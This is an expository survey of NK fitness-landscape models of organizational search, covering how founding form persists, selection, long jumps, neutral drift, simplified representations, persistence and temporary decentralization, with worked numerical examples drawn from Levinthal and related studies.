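Marios Bisilkas (2010), in a paper that borrows Levinthal's title, repeated his basic experiments and got very similar results. Both studies used 100 organizations, N = 10, and K = 0, 1 and 5. Bisilkas placed the organizations at random, ran 100 landscapes for each value of K, and counted how many different forms remained when the organizations stopped changing. He also measured the average number of attributes on which two organizations differed.

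| K | Forms left after local search | Average difference | Forms left after long jumps | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 4.7 |

100 organizations placed at random among the 1,024 possible forms start with about 95 different forms, and any two differ on five attributes on average. When K = 0, local search takes them all to the same form, because the landscape has only one peak. When K = 5, local search still improves their fitness, but they end up with about 25 different forms and differ from one another as much as they did at the start.

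The long-jump figures are harder to interpret. A long jump can reach any form, so organizations stop for good only at the global peak, and with enough jumps they would all end there whatever the value of K. Many of the organizations spread across the 13 forms left at K = 5 must not yet have found a better form when the run ended, since better forms get rarer with each improvement.

### Why the founding form persists

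Levinthal's best-known result is that when a landscape has several peaks, an organization's form at founding has a lasting effect on its later form, because its starting point determines which peaks local search can reach.

A small example in Frenken, Marengo and Valente's *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation* shows how strong the effect can be. It swaps the scores of 010 and 111 in Kauffman and Weinberger's three-choice example, so the peaks are 100, at 0.83, and 010, at 0.70. Uphill paths lead to the lower peak from seven of the eight configurations, but to the higher peak from only five (the paper counts four). Organizations founded at 001 or 011 can reach only the lower peak. If 100 organizations start at random and take random improving steps, about 31 end on the higher peak and 69 on the lower one. The 69 made no mistakes, since each accepted only changes that improved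 its fitness.

An organization also keeps more of its founding form when K is high. On a landscape with N = 10 and K = 9, a climb takes about three steps, so an organization keeps roughly seven of its ten original attributes. With K = 0, it changes about five attributes and ends up identical to every other organization, so its founding form can't be inferred from its present one.

This explains why organizations in the same industry can differ for decades even if they have equally good managers and information, but other mechanisms, such as competition, also produce lasting differences. Levinthal's organizations don't compete, so a crowded peak is as good as an empty one. Bisilkas changed this by making organizations with similar forms share customers. When customers rewarded even small differences, local search left about 88 forms on the landscape with K = 0, even though it has a single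 peak. When customers ignored small differences, the landscape with K = 5 ended up with 11 forms, compared with 25 without competition. He suggests that an organization pushed away from its rivals may get lucky and find another hill. The number of different forms in a real industry is therefore weak evidence about how strongly their attributes interact.

Competition can also trap an organization that isn't on a peak of the underlying landscape. If rivals already occupy all the neighbouring forms, any single change makes the organization worse off.

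### What selection can and cannot do

Frenken and colleagues argue that markets can't be relied on to correct poor decisions when the parts of a firm interact strongly. Selection can only act on the forms that firms have found, so it can't favour the best form if no firm has reached it. This challenges an argument economists have often used, which Milton Friedman made in 1953, that it doesn't matter how firms actually decide because only those that behave as if they were optimizing will survive.

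Levinthal found that selection does affect which forms remain after local search. How much it does so depends on how harsh it is and on what replaces the organizations that fail. Levinthal and Posen use a simple rule for the first part. An organization with fitness F survives each period with probability

(F / F_best)^Z

where F_best is the fitness of the best organization in the population and Z is the strength of selection. With Z = 0 nobody fails, and a higher Z makes any gap behind the leader more dangerous.

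In the population of 31 organizations on the higher peak and 69 on the lower one, with Z = 1, those on the higher peak always survive. Those on the lower peak survive each period with probability 0.70/0.83, or about 84 per cent. If each organization that fails is replaced by a newcomer that copies a randomly chosen survivor, about 71 per cent of the population is on the higher peak after ten periods. If newcomers instead start at random and climb, the figure is about 58 per cent, because most of them end up on the lower peak. However, starting at random may lead newcomers to a peak that no organization occupies, which copying never does. Levinthal and Posen left newcomers out of their model because either choice would have affected their results.

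Harsher selection can also keep organizations on low peaks. Frenken and colleagues point out that organizations can cross to a higher peak by small steps only if selection is weak enough for them to survive a decline in fitness.

### When the environment changes

Levinthal also studied what happens when the landscape changes, and found that tightly coupled organizations then fail at high rates. Successful reorientation was strongly associated with survival for these organizations, but not for loosely coupled ones, which could adapt by local search.

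A variation on the example of the manufacturer with three choices shows why. Suppose two manufacturers are mass producers (000) with a fitness of 0.80, because customers want cheap standard goods. Then customers start to prefer variety. For both manufacturers, the fitness of mass production drops to 0.60, and flexible production (111) is now the best design, at 0.80. The loosely coupled manufacturer's choices don't affect one another, and each choice now contributes 0.6 if it is 0 and 0.8 if it is 1. The tightly coupled manufacturer has the earlier fitness table, in which every mixed design scores 0.43 or less.

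Assume that a rival already has a fitness of 0.80 and that Z = 1. Each manufacturer makes its changes at the start of a period and then faces selection.

| Response | Fitness in the first three periods | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely coupled, one change per period | 0.67, 0.73, 0.80 | 76% |
| Tightly coupled, no change | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 42% |
| Tightly coupled, one change per period | 0.37, 0.43, 0.80 | 25% |
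| Tightly coupled, three changes at once | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 100% |

Both manufacturers face the same shock and have the same best design. The loosely coupled one can reach that design through changes that each improve its performance immediately. The tightly coupled one has no better neighbouring design, so under local search it keeps its current design and has a 25 per cent chance of failing in every period. Its chance of surviving ten periods is about 6 per cent.

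Suppose the tightly coupled manufacturer also considers one of the eight designs at random each period and adopts it if it is better. Only 111 is better, so the manufacturer has a one in eight chance of finding it each period. Its chance of surviving ten periods rises to about 37 per cent, and 96 per cent of the survivors in a population of such manufacturers would have reoriented. Levinthal found this same association between survival and reorientation. Loosely coupled manufacturers can survive without reorienting, because small steps are enough.

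Levinthal's result concerns successful changes, so it doesn't mean that struggling organizations should reorganize as drastically as possible. The manufacturer in the example tests a design before adopting it. If it jumped to a random design instead, it would land on a mixed one, and be worse off, six times out of eight. Levinthal and Posen cite a study of the US car industry by Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, who found that changes requiring new structures and routines raised the risk of failure, while changes that built on existing ones did not. That is compatible with Levinthal's model if most drastic changes are unsuccessful.

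Another study they cite fits the model less well. Olav Sorenson studied computer workstation manufacturers that made their own components, which ties the design of one part to the design of others. This interdependence raised firm mortality except in fast-moving environments, where Levinthal's model would lead one to expect the most trouble.

Chang and Harrington (2006), in *Agent-Based Models of Organizations*, object that Levinthal treats each organization as a single agent that learns. They think a meaningful model needs agents smaller than the organization, with their own information and goals. The objection matters most for reorientation. In the example, changing machines, training and catalogue together is no harder than changing one of them. In a real firm, three departments would have to agree, and at least one would probably be worse off.

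### Competency traps are a different problem

Organizations also get stuck for a reason unrelated to ruggedness, the competency trap, which Barbara Levitt and James March described in their 1988 review of organizational learning. An organization that gets good results with an inferior procedure keeps using it and becomes more skilled at it, so it never gains enough experience with a better procedure to make that one worth using.

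Suppose a firm has used its accounting software for years and gets a score of 0.7 from it. A new package would score 0.9 after a year's practice, but only 0.5 in its first month. The firm tries it for a month, sees a worse result and goes back. It then gets even better at the old software, so the new package will look worse by comparison at the next trial. This can happen with K = 0, because the software's score doesn't depend on the firm's other choices.

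The trial misled this firm, because the new software was better. When the mass producer buys reprogrammable machines, its results accurately show no improvement, and using the machines for longer won't help. Even if it could measure the fitness of every neighbouring configuration perfectly, it would find none better than its own.

The remedies differ too. A firm in a competency trap should persist with the new procedure long enough to learn it, or judge it by what practised users achieve. A firm on a local peak has to change other things at the same time. Both problems begin with a disappointing trial, so a manager may not know which one the firm has. One test is to keep the change for a while and alter nothing else. If performance recovers, the problem was lack of practice. The two can be hard to separate, since retraining workers to use a new machine might count as practice or as a change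 to a second choice.

In Levinthal and Posen's simulations of search on a rugged landscape, some organizations could evaluate a change before adopting it, and adopted only improvements. Others had to adopt each change to find out what it did, and reversed it in the next period if it made things worse. Those with perfect foresight improved faster, but both groups ended up with an average fitness of 0.69. By the same reasoning, an AI system that tested edits to its own code perfectly would reach a local peak sooner, but the peak would be no higher on average.

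Accurate feedback can also mislead a firm when it comes from the wrong market. Levinthal's later book, *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation*, discusses Clayton Christensen's study of the disk-drive industry in these terms. The same combination of cost, weight, processing capability and power consumption can seem much more valuable in one market than in another. A firm that learns only from its present customers may therefore judge their preferences correctly and still reject a design that other customers would want.

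### Selecting among organizations that are still learning

In his 2007 paper with Hart Posen, Levinthal returned to the combination of adaptation and selection. Selection depends on an organization's current performance, but an organization that is still adapting will perform differently later. Selection may remove it during a bad spell even though it would have become one of the best.

Levinthal and Posen simulated 200 organizations with 20 choices each, divided into two halves such as research and marketing. Each choice depended on five others in its own half and about two in the other half. Each organization had two attempts at improvement per period for 100 periods, and the results are averages over 100 runs. Without selection, all the search methods reached the same average fitness of 0.69, but some reached it more steadily than others.

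They then added selection harsh enough to remove about 95 per cent of the organizations over the 100 periods. To measure how well selection worked, they compared the survivors with the organizations that would have been best at the end if none had failed. Each survivor outside this top group counted as an error.

| How organizations search | Correlation between fitness in period 15 and at the end | Survivors outside the top group |
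|---|---|---|
| Test a change, then adopt it if better | 0.52 | 65% |
| Adopt a change, then reverse it if worse | 0.36 | 71% |
| Work on one half only until period 30 | 0.27 | 77% |

About ten organizations survive, but only about three of them are among the ten best. That is still far better than removing organizations at random, which would give an error rate of 95 per cent. Most of the errors occur because early fitness is only weakly correlated with final fitness. Even for the steadiest method, fitness in period 15 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in final fitness. Organizations that work on one half at a time look good early, but much of what they have learned becomes obsolete when they start on the other half.

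These differences affect which kind of organization survives. Levinthal and Posen mixed organizations that test changes before adopting them with organizations that adopt changes blindly. Under harsh selection, those that test made up 63 per cent of the survivors. The best performer was also one that tests nearly 80 per cent of the time. Yet the two kinds would have performed equally well on average if all of them had survived.

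The effect on average fitness is much smaller. After harsh selection, the survivors that tested changes first were only 0.0047 fitter than those that adopted them blindly. Levinthal and Posen report this as a 9 per cent larger gain from selection, which implies that selection raises average fitness by roughly 0.05 with either method.

When selection used the last 20 periods instead of only the current one, the error rate rose for organizations that improved steadily. Their fitness never falls, so the latest figure is the best guide to where they will end up, and older figures lower the estimate. Past performance helped slightly with organizations that adopted changes blindly, because it smoothed out their failed experiments. A single round of selection at period 15, which Levinthal and Posen compare to venture capital, produced more errors than selection in every period.

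They also conclude that milder selection makes fewer errors, and suggest that this might be better for society. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because choosing the best 100 out of 200 organizations is much easier than choosing the best ten. When selection removed only half of the organizations, the error rate for blind adopters was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent under harsh selection. Random removal would give error rates of about 50 and 95 per cent, so both observed rates were roughly three quarters of what chance would produce.

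Selection in the simulations removed individual organizations that would have ended up higher. This doesn't show that selection removes better methods of search, because all the methods had the same long-run average. Levinthal and Posen do expect selection to work against a more exploratory method that reaches higher peaks in the long run but has larger swings on the way, because an organization using it has to survive the swings before it can benefit from the peak. They didn't simulate such a method, and their landscapes never changed.

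## How a single organization can leave a local peak

Some of Levinthal's tightly coupled organizations left their peaks by long jumps that happened to land on a better form. Researchers have modelled three other ways to leave a peak without help from other organizations. A searcher can drift through changes that leave its fitness the same, use a simplified picture of the landscape to pick a region, or keep going in one direction through losses. Jumping and drifting require only more trials, but the other two methods depend on how good the searcher's knowledge is.

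### Long jumps and the doubling law

Kauffman and Levin explain long jumps with a walk in the Alps. Someone who moves one metre sideways stays at almost the same altitude, but the altitude 50 kilometres away is unrelated to the starting one. Similarly, a searcher who changes enough choices at once reaches designs whose fitness is unrelated to the old design's, even if close neighbours have similar fitness. Any other design can be reached in one jump, so the only obstacle is the time it takes to find a better one.

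A searcher who tests one jump at a time and keeps only improvements therefore slows down in the same way as a climber on an uncorrelated landscape. Each improvement halves the number of better designs and doubles the wait for the next success. Starting from an average design, the waits are about two trials, then four, then eight.

Kauffman and Levin's main case is a large population. In every round, all but one of its members test a long jump from the current best design, and the whole population then moves to the best result. It finds an improvement in each of the first two rounds and waits about 1.5 rounds for the next. After that the wait doubles every time, to 3 rounds, then 6, then 12. The number of improvements S after G rounds is about

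S = log₂ G + 1

which is 11 after 1,000 rounds and 21 after a million. A larger population climbs further in its first rounds, but the number of improvements hardly depends on its size. Nothing in the derivation is specific to biology, so it applies equally to a firm or to an AI system that redesigns itself at random.

The formula somewhat overestimates the number of improvements, because its derivation treats every jump as an average one. Kauffman and Levin point out a link to the theory of records, which studies how often a series of random numbers reaches a new high. The expected number of records grows with the natural logarithm of the number of draws. Each doubling of the rounds therefore adds about 0.7 improvements instead of one, and 1,000 rounds yield seven or eight. When Kauffman and Levin tested random rearrangements of a salesman's route through 100 cities, they found about 0.8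 improvements per doubling. Their simulations of gene networks came closer to the formula's prediction of one.

Kauffman and Levin also used the 100-city problem to compare jumps of different lengths. In each round they kept the best route so far and tested 19 altered copies of it, with one, two, three or four changes per copy. Each change swapped the positions of two cities. With one change, improvements came quickly but stopped after about 60 steps. With two or three, they continued for all 1,000 rounds and slowed only a little. Four changes worked less well than three, and completely random routes were slower still. Kauffman and Levin counted improvements, not kilometres saved, so the test shows which searches kept finding better routes but not which found the shortest one.

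One explanation is that a searcher who has found a good hill shouldn't throw that information away. Early on, distant designs are the better choice, because half of them are improvements and some are large ones. Once the searcher is well above average, distant improvements are rare and small steps find more. At the local peak, only a jump that lands on the side of another high hill helps. The searcher then climbs that hill too, so the next jump must beat a higher position and takes more than twice as long to find.

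To switch from local search to long jumps, a searcher has to know when it has reached a local peak. In *An Algorithm to Effect Prompt Termination of Myopic Local Search*, Chanda (2021) points out that the standard NK searcher cannot tell, so it keeps testing one random flip per period after it reaches a peak. Chanda's version tests the choices in order and stops when all N flips have failed. With N = 16 and a limit of at least 100 tests, it reached practically the same fitness as the standard searcher with fewer tests. A firm could use the tests it saves for long jumps.

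For the mass producer, the only better design requires all three changes. Finding it by testing the seven alternatives in random order takes four tests on average. If 20 choices had to change together, there would be 1,048,575 alternatives, and the search would take more than half a million tests on average.

A firm can also invest in searching more widely without resorting to random jumps. *The Value of Moderate Obsession*, by Winter, Cattani and Dorsch, describes an unpublished model by the management scholar Jan Rivkin in which a firm invests in the ability to assess changes to as many as M policies at once. This ability is worth more when the environment keeps changing, because the firm has to search repeatedly. It costs more as M rises, because there are more designs to assess. With 20 policies, 20 designs are one change away, 210 are within two changes and 1,350 are within three.

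Long jumps also get worse as systems grow, so the complexity catastrophe affects them as well as local search. Kauffman and Levin let gene networks evolve towards a target pattern by rewiring half of their connections at a time. An average network matched half of the target. After 100 rounds, the best networks with 20 genes matched 88 per cent of it, those with 50 genes 77 per cent, and those with 100 genes 67 per cent.

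### Changes that make no difference

Neutral changes can let a searcher leave a peak without losing fitness, because each one gives it new neighbours. Lobo, Miller and Fontana (2004), in *Neutrality in Technological Landscapes*, picture chains of equally good designs as ridges that run across the landscape. Their example from software is refactoring, in which programmers rewrite code without altering what it does. Users notice no difference, but the tidier code is easier to extend.

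Lobo and colleagues added neutrality to the NK model by sorting fitness values into equal bins and treating all designs in a bin as equally good. They justify this partly on the grounds that a firm often can't tell whether a small change has helped. Their searcher accepts any neighbour in the same or a higher bin. They ran 1,000 searches for each setting, with N = 100 and three options per choice, and compared them with ordinary local search.

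Lobo and colleagues found that drifting among equally scored designs helped only on the most rugged landscape they tried, where the correlation between neighbours was 0.2. On the others, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, drifting searchers were slower and tended to end up lower. With N = 100, a correlation of 0.2 means each choice depends on about 79 of the other 99, and few real designs are probably that interdependent. Lobo and colleagues think their method understates the benefit of drifting, because sorting scores into bins doesn't ensure that the equal designs form long connected paths. A model that builds in such paths might show a larger benefit.

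A searcher can also move from the top of a bin to the bottom without noticing the loss, so some apparent neutral drift is really a tolerance for small declines. This tolerance wouldn't help the mass producer, because the drop from its own score of 0.60 to its neighbours' 0.37 is too large.

Jain and Kogut (2014), in *Memory and Organizational Evolvability in a Neutral Landscape*, added the cost of moving. They simulated firms with ten choices and ten bins for 250 periods, at values of K from 2 to 8. Drifting firms trailed ordinary climbers for about the first 25 periods but ended 1 to 5 per cent ahead. Jain and Kogut then charged firms 0.5 per move, roughly one period's earnings, and discounted future earnings by 5 per cent a year. Drifting firms were now worth less than climbers at every value of K, because they made many more moves and their gains came late.

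Firms gained more from drifting when they had a memory. Jain and Kogut let firms remember their last 25 positions, so they didn't repeat old moves and, when stuck, could go back and try a neighbour they had passed over. Computer scientists call a store of earlier designs, including inferior ones, an archive. A small example with three choices and bins 0.2 wide shows how it works.

| Type of search | Path | Final fitness | Present value |
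|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing only | 000, 001 | 0.59 | 137 |
| Drifting | 000, 001, 101 | 0.48 | 111 |
| Drifting with memory | 000, 001, 101, back to 001, then 011, 010, 110 | 0.79 | 180 |

The firm without a memory drifts to 101 and gets stuck there, worse off than the climber. The firm with a memory returns to 001 and takes the other way out. Its fitness falls from 0.59 to 0.55 and then 0.42, all three values in the same bin, before it reaches the global peak. Plain climbers gain only about 1 to 2 per cent in fitness from a memory, because they can move only to designs fitter than their current peak.

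In the simulations, a memory of five positions was already useful, and more than 25 added little. Even faulty recall helped, since a misremembered position is a new place to start from. At K = 4, drifting firms with imperfect memories were worth about 56 per cent more than drifting firms without any. That comparison does not include firms that only climb, and drifting with memory would be worth more than climbing only if drifting without it kept at least 64 per cent of the climbers' value. The results therefore support keeping a record of past positions more strongly than they support drifting.

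### A simplified picture of the landscape

Managers usually jump with some idea of which kind of design will work, and that idea may be useful even if it leaves out most of the detail. Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, modelled such an idea as a simplified representation that covers only some of the N choices.

According to Winter and colleagues' account of the model, each setting of the covered choices has a score equal to the average fitness of all the full designs that share it. The organization uses these scores to make a long jump to a promising setting, changing as many of the covered choices as necessary, and then improves its position by local search.

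Suppose the manufacturer's picture covers only its machines. The four designs with dedicated machines have an average fitness of 0.44, and the four with reprogrammable machines average 0.51. The mass producer therefore buys reprogrammable machines, and its fitness falls from 0.60 to 0.37. The picture helps only if the firm then keeps the machines while it improves its other two choices, in which case every improving step leads to flexible production at 0.80. If it also reconsiders the machines and takes the best available step, it goes straight back to mass production.

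An accurate picture can also lead an organization to the lower peak. Kauffman and Weinberger's example has peaks at 100 (0.83) and 111 (0.70). A picture that covers only the middle choice correctly gives an average of 0.55 for designs with a 0 there and 0.57 for designs with a 1. An organization that sets the middle choice to 1 and keeps it there ends up at 111 and cannot reach 100. A picture that covers only the last choice leads to 100 instead.

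Changing the picture can therefore help or hurt. If an organization at 111 starts paying attention to the last choice instead of the middle one, it moves to 110, loses a little fitness, and then climbs to 100. An organization that makes the opposite change at 100 also passes through 110, but ends up lower, at 111. In either case, it gives up a position it had already improved.

In their simulations, Gavetti and Levinthal found that even crude representations of the landscape were a powerful guide to the early stages of search. When they added selection, organizations that used representations tended to take over the population. Organizations that changed their representation generally performed much worse than those that kept it, although a change could sometimes be effective.

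The model gives the organization the average fitness of each region, which makes search easier than it would be if the organization had to work out the fitness of every design in the region. With ten choices and a picture that covers three, each average covers 128 designs. The averages help less when K is high. At K = 9, the fitness of a single design typically differs from the overall average by about 0.09, but averages over 128 unrelated designs differ from it by less than 0.01. The picture therefore gives almost no guidance where climbing is hardest.

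Farjoun (2008) describes a later model by Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin in which managers form their picture of the landscape by analogy. Managers in a new industry pick out the features that seem important, recall which broad policies worked in other industries with those features, and start local search from there. This works best when they identify the features that really distinguish their industry. The economist Richard Nelson, whose objection Winter and colleagues report, thinks the landscape itself is partly a product of what people believe is worth attending to, so feedback can change how they understand the problem as well as their position on the landscape.

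A firm can also know which design to move to and still not move. NCR, which made mechanical cash registers, bought an electronics company in 1953 but switched to electronic registers only many years later, during a severe competitive crisis. For this reason, Winter and colleagues let the firms in their model move only one step at a time, whatever those firms believe about distant designs.

### Keeping to a direction through losses

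Each firm in Winter and colleagues' model has a preferred direction, which may represent foresight, a principle or an obsession. One of their examples is the semiconductor industry's long commitment to making circuits smaller. The firm scores each neighbouring position by a weighted average of the change in fitness and how closely the step follows the preferred direction. The weight on direction, v, ranges from 0 (pure hill climbing) to 1 (ignoring fitness).

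Their landscape is a surface over a grid of 64 by 64 points, not an NK landscape. They build it by adding up waves of different lengths, and it looks like real terrain. The short waves make it rugged. Each point has eight neighbours, and a firm can walk in the same direction for dozens of steps. In the NK model, a firm that has changed a choice can only change that choice back, so moving in one direction means moving toward a particular design, which is at most N steps away.

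The weight v determines how large a loss a firm will accept. With the paper's default scaling, and assuming that a firm stays put when no step has a positive score, a firm will accept a loss of up to 0.8 for a step straight ahead if v = 0.2, up to 3.1 if v = 0.5, and up to 12.5 if v = 0.8. For comparison, the highest point on a typical landscape is about 100.

Winter and colleagues simulated 500 firms on each of 100 landscapes. Each firm started in one corner at zero fitness and made about 100 moves or attempts. The table gives the average final fitness of firms that headed roughly for the middle of the grid, where fitness tends to be highest. On the tilted landscapes, fitness also rises towards the far side.

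| Landscape | v = 0.2 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugged | 64 | 87 | 21 |
| Smooth | 96 | 94 | 9 |
| Rugged, tilted | 84 | 94 | 73 |
| Smooth, tilted | 101 | 91 | 73 |

On rugged ground, the firms with the middle weight did best, because the others either stopped on low peaks or crossed the high ground and continued down the far side. Winter and colleagues hadn't been sure that any weight would avoid both mistakes. The middle weight works because low hills on their landscapes have gentle slopes and high peaks have steep ones. A firm that accepts small losses can leave a low hill but stops at a high peak, where every step down is too large a loss.

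The NK model has a similar pattern. When a firm changes one choice, K + 1 of the N contributions take new random values, so the firm loses on average (K + 1)/N of its fitness advantage over the average design. With N = 20 and K = 4, the average loss is 0.025 from a fitness of 0.60 and about 0.06 from 0.75. A firm with a moderate tolerance for losses would therefore tend to leave low positions more readily than high ones.

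Persistence is riskier on a smooth landscape. A broad hilltop has no steep edge to stop the firm, so even a small preference for continuing in the same direction moves it away from the best point. Winter and colleagues suggest that an organization there may want to create steep edges deliberately. A factory can do this, for example, by keeping little stock in reserve, so that every small fault disrupts production at once.

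The result depends on firms having roughly the right idea. When some groups aimed 22.5 degrees to one side of the middle, the middle weight still did best on rugged ground, scoring 81 compared with 62 and 36 for the other weights. No group, though, started out heading away from the high ground. The simulations show that following a vague but broadly correct belief is worth some losses, but they don't support persisting in a random direction. Contrary to what Winter and colleagues expected, a wider spread of directions within a group also lowered its average.

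Persistence is riskier when weak performance can kill a firm. When customers turned to variety, the tightly coupled manufacturer was less likely to survive the first three periods if it switched to flexible production one change at a time than if it stayed where it was. But once it had switched, it was as fit as its best rival and safe from selection, whereas a firm that stayed could fail in any period. From the fifth period on, it was more likely to have survived if it had switched.

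## Dividing the search and copying others

The persistent firms in Winter and colleagues' model accept losses in performance on purpose. A firm can also lose performance by accident when it divides its choices among departments and each department improves only its own part. If the choices interact, one department's improvement can reduce the other departments' performance by more than it raises its own. These losses can help the firm by moving it off a low peak that a well-informed head office would never leave.

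### Three managers and a head office

Frenken and colleagues illustrate this with a three-choice example that has peaks at 100 and 010. They list each choice's contribution as well as the fitness of the whole.

| Configuration | Contributions of choices 1, 2 and 3 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.53 |
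| 100 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.43 |

A head office that changes one choice at a time to raise the fitness of the whole firm stops at 010, a local peak, because all three neighbours score less than its 0.70. Suppose instead that the firm gives each choice to a manager who looks only at that choice's contribution. Manager 3 moves the firm to 011 because this raises her contribution from 0.5 to 0.8, but the other two contributions drop and the firm's fitness falls to 0.53. So the divided firm does not stay at 010. It stops only where no manager can improve his or her own contribution, and in this example the only such place is 100, the global peak.

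Whether the divided firm reaches 100 depends on how the managers act. If they take turns in random order, the firm moves from 011 to 111 and then to 110. From 110, manager 1 wants to go back to 010 and manager 2 wants to go to 100. If manager 1 moves first, the firm repeats the cycle, but eventually manager 2 moves first and the firm reaches 100.

If the managers all act at the same time, the firm never reaches 100. At 110, managers 1 and 2 both make their changes, which moves the firm to 000. All three managers then expect to gain by changing, and the firm moves to 111. Manager 3 then changes back, which returns the firm to 110. The managers' forecasts fail because their colleagues move too. At 000, for example, manager 3 expects a contribution of 0.9 and gets 0.1. The firm cycles through these three designs forever, with an average fitness of 0.51.

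The circling becomes useful if the head office interrupts it, because from any of the three designs, the best available step for the whole firm leads to 100. A firm that never divides stays at 0.70, one that stays divided averages 0.51, and one that divides for a time and then reunites gets 0.83. But if the firm reunites too soon, after only one change, it is at 011, and the best step leads back to 010.

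Division doesn't help every firm. In the earlier example, no manager at the mass producer (000) wants to change, because doing so would cut their own contribution from 0.6 to 0.2. Dividing a firm can move it off a peak only if some unit gains from a change that harms the whole firm.

### Dividing for a time

In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003) simulated firms searching for better sets of choices that a change in their environment had made available. They compared three kinds of organization. A centralized firm makes every decision at the level of the whole firm. A decentralized firm has two divisions that decide independently. The third kind starts out decentralized and later reintegrates. When a firm's activities interacted strongly, neither permanent structure did well, and the firms that decentralized temporarily performed best in the end.

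A centralized firm stops at the first peak it climbs. A permanently divided firm keeps moving but can't settle on a good design, because each division keeps upsetting what the other has worked out. A firm that divides only for a time goes through this disturbance first, then makes a coordinated climb. Dividing the firm has this effect only if some interactions cross the boundary between divisions. If the two divisions didn't affect each other, every change that helped one would also help the firm, and the divided firm would stop at the same peaks as the centralized one.

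Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006), in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, use this idea to reinterpret three puzzling cases. Schwab, a discount broker, set up its online business as an independent subsidiary and later merged it with its conventional operations. They suggest that the company may have followed an effective sequence, exploring first and coordinating afterwards, rather than correcting a mistake. Toyota lets departments overlap when developing vehicles, even where it could separate their decisions cleanly. At an American industrial computing company, senior executives set off a burst of innovation by restricting how much their subordinates explored. Rivkin and Siggelkow argue that all three arrangements kept the firm from settling on a design before it had looked widely enough.

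Their simulations show that such arrangements can work, but the cases are weaker evidence. Schwab's history fits both readings equally well, since nobody knows what an integrated Schwab would have found. A firm also has to stop exploring once it has a good design, and Rivkin and Siggelkow consider balancing search and stability a central challenge of organizing.

Sometimes accepting a worse design could have a similar effect to dividing the search. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023), in *Mendelian explorations*, tested this on landscapes with 12 choices. When a neighbour was only somewhat worse than the current design, their searchers moved to it 5 per cent of the time. On landscapes where each choice was independent of the others, these searchers had lower average fitness than plain climbers, who always reached the single peak. On landscapes where each choice depended on seven others,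 plain climbers quickly got stuck, while those who accepted losses kept climbing slowly.

They also took each design's worse neighbours and measured what share of the designs one step beyond them were better than the original. That share rose steadily with the number of interactions. A bad neighbour is a sign that everything beyond it is bad too when the landscape is smooth, but it is weak evidence when the landscape is rugged, so a searcher who rejects it may miss a good design beyond it.

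Marengo and colleagues then made the searchers' measurements of fitness unreliable. Deliberately accepting worse designs no longer made a significant difference, because the errors already led searchers to accept them. A manager who judges only her own part makes similar mistakes, because her contribution, even when measured correctly, is an unreliable guide to the firm's fitness.

### Where to draw the boundaries

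Firms divide their choices mainly because a large design is too much for one team to search. Frenken and colleagues study a searcher who splits the design into blocks, picks a block, changes any number of the choices in it at once, and keeps the new design if overall fitness improves. How the searcher draws the blocks determines which designs are neighbours, and therefore which are peaks.

In the three-choice example, a searcher who puts choices 1 and 2 in the same block can go from 010 to 100 in one step, so 010 is no longer a peak. It is still a peak for a searcher who groups choices 2 and 3, or 1 and 3. All three searchers face the same fitness table and use blocks of the same size, but only the first groups the two choices that have to change together.

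Larger blocks remove more peaks but take longer to search. With 12 choices split into equal blocks, the rank argument gives the expected number of peaks when neighbours' fitness values are unrelated.

| Choices per block | Neighbours of each design | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 315 |
| 2 | 18 | 216 |
| 3 | 28 | 141 |
| 4 | 45 | 89 |
| 6 | 126 | 32 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1 |

If the landscape has real modules, a searcher whose blocks match them can search quickly without getting stuck. Frenken and colleagues built landscapes from three separate groups of four choices and ran 30 searchers of each of the six types in the table. Searchers with blocks of four all found the global peak quickly. Those with smaller blocks got stuck. Those with a single block of 12 could reach any design in one step, but they improved very slowly because they had 4,096 designs to try. Searchers with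 blocks of six did badly because their blocks cut one of the real modules in half.

Real modules are rarely so separate, and Frenken and colleagues found that random NK landscapes almost never split into independent blocks. Even when each choice interacts with few others, guaranteeing the global peak usually requires searching nearly all 12 choices together. The blocks can be much smaller if the searcher accepts a design within, say, 20 per cent of the best. If the searcher works on all the blocks in parallel, each choice removed from the largest block halves the search time.

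Competition favors this compromise. In another set of simulations, Frenken and colleagues replaced the 30 worst of 180 searchers after every ten trials with newcomers that used the same blocks as successful survivors but started elsewhere. When all 12 choices interacted, only searchers with one large block were sure to find the global peak eventually, but searchers with smaller blocks settled quickly on lower peaks and displaced them. The same thing happened on a landscape with three modules of four choices and a single weak link from each module to another. Blocks of four did best there, although they ignore those links, and even blocks of three, which don't match the modules, beat the single large block.

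Engineers don't know the true modules in advance. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, quote a newspaper account of how Intel designed its Itanium chip with a team of up to 500 people. Separate groups each worked on one module, and when engineers first combined the modules, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Later, engineers made small changes to their own modules to speed up slow signals, which upset the timing of other modules and forced other groups to redo their work. Ethiraj and Levinthal also cite a proof that finding the best way to split a complex product into modules is a problem too hard to solve in general.

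They therefore asked what happens when designers guess wrong. In their model, each team picks one of its choices at random every period and changes it if this improves the performance of its own module. All teams do this at the same time, so with 30 choices, five teams test five changes per period and a single team tests one.

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, a firm that divides a design into too few modules improves slowly and can get stuck on an inferior design. Dividing it into too many is worse, because when teams are responsible for small fragments of a real module, each team's changes keep altering the conditions under which the others made their choices, and the firm cycles without improving. They conclude that a designer who is unsure how many modules to use should err toward too few. A moderate amount of interference between teams is still useful, because it keeps the firm from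 settling on a design too early.

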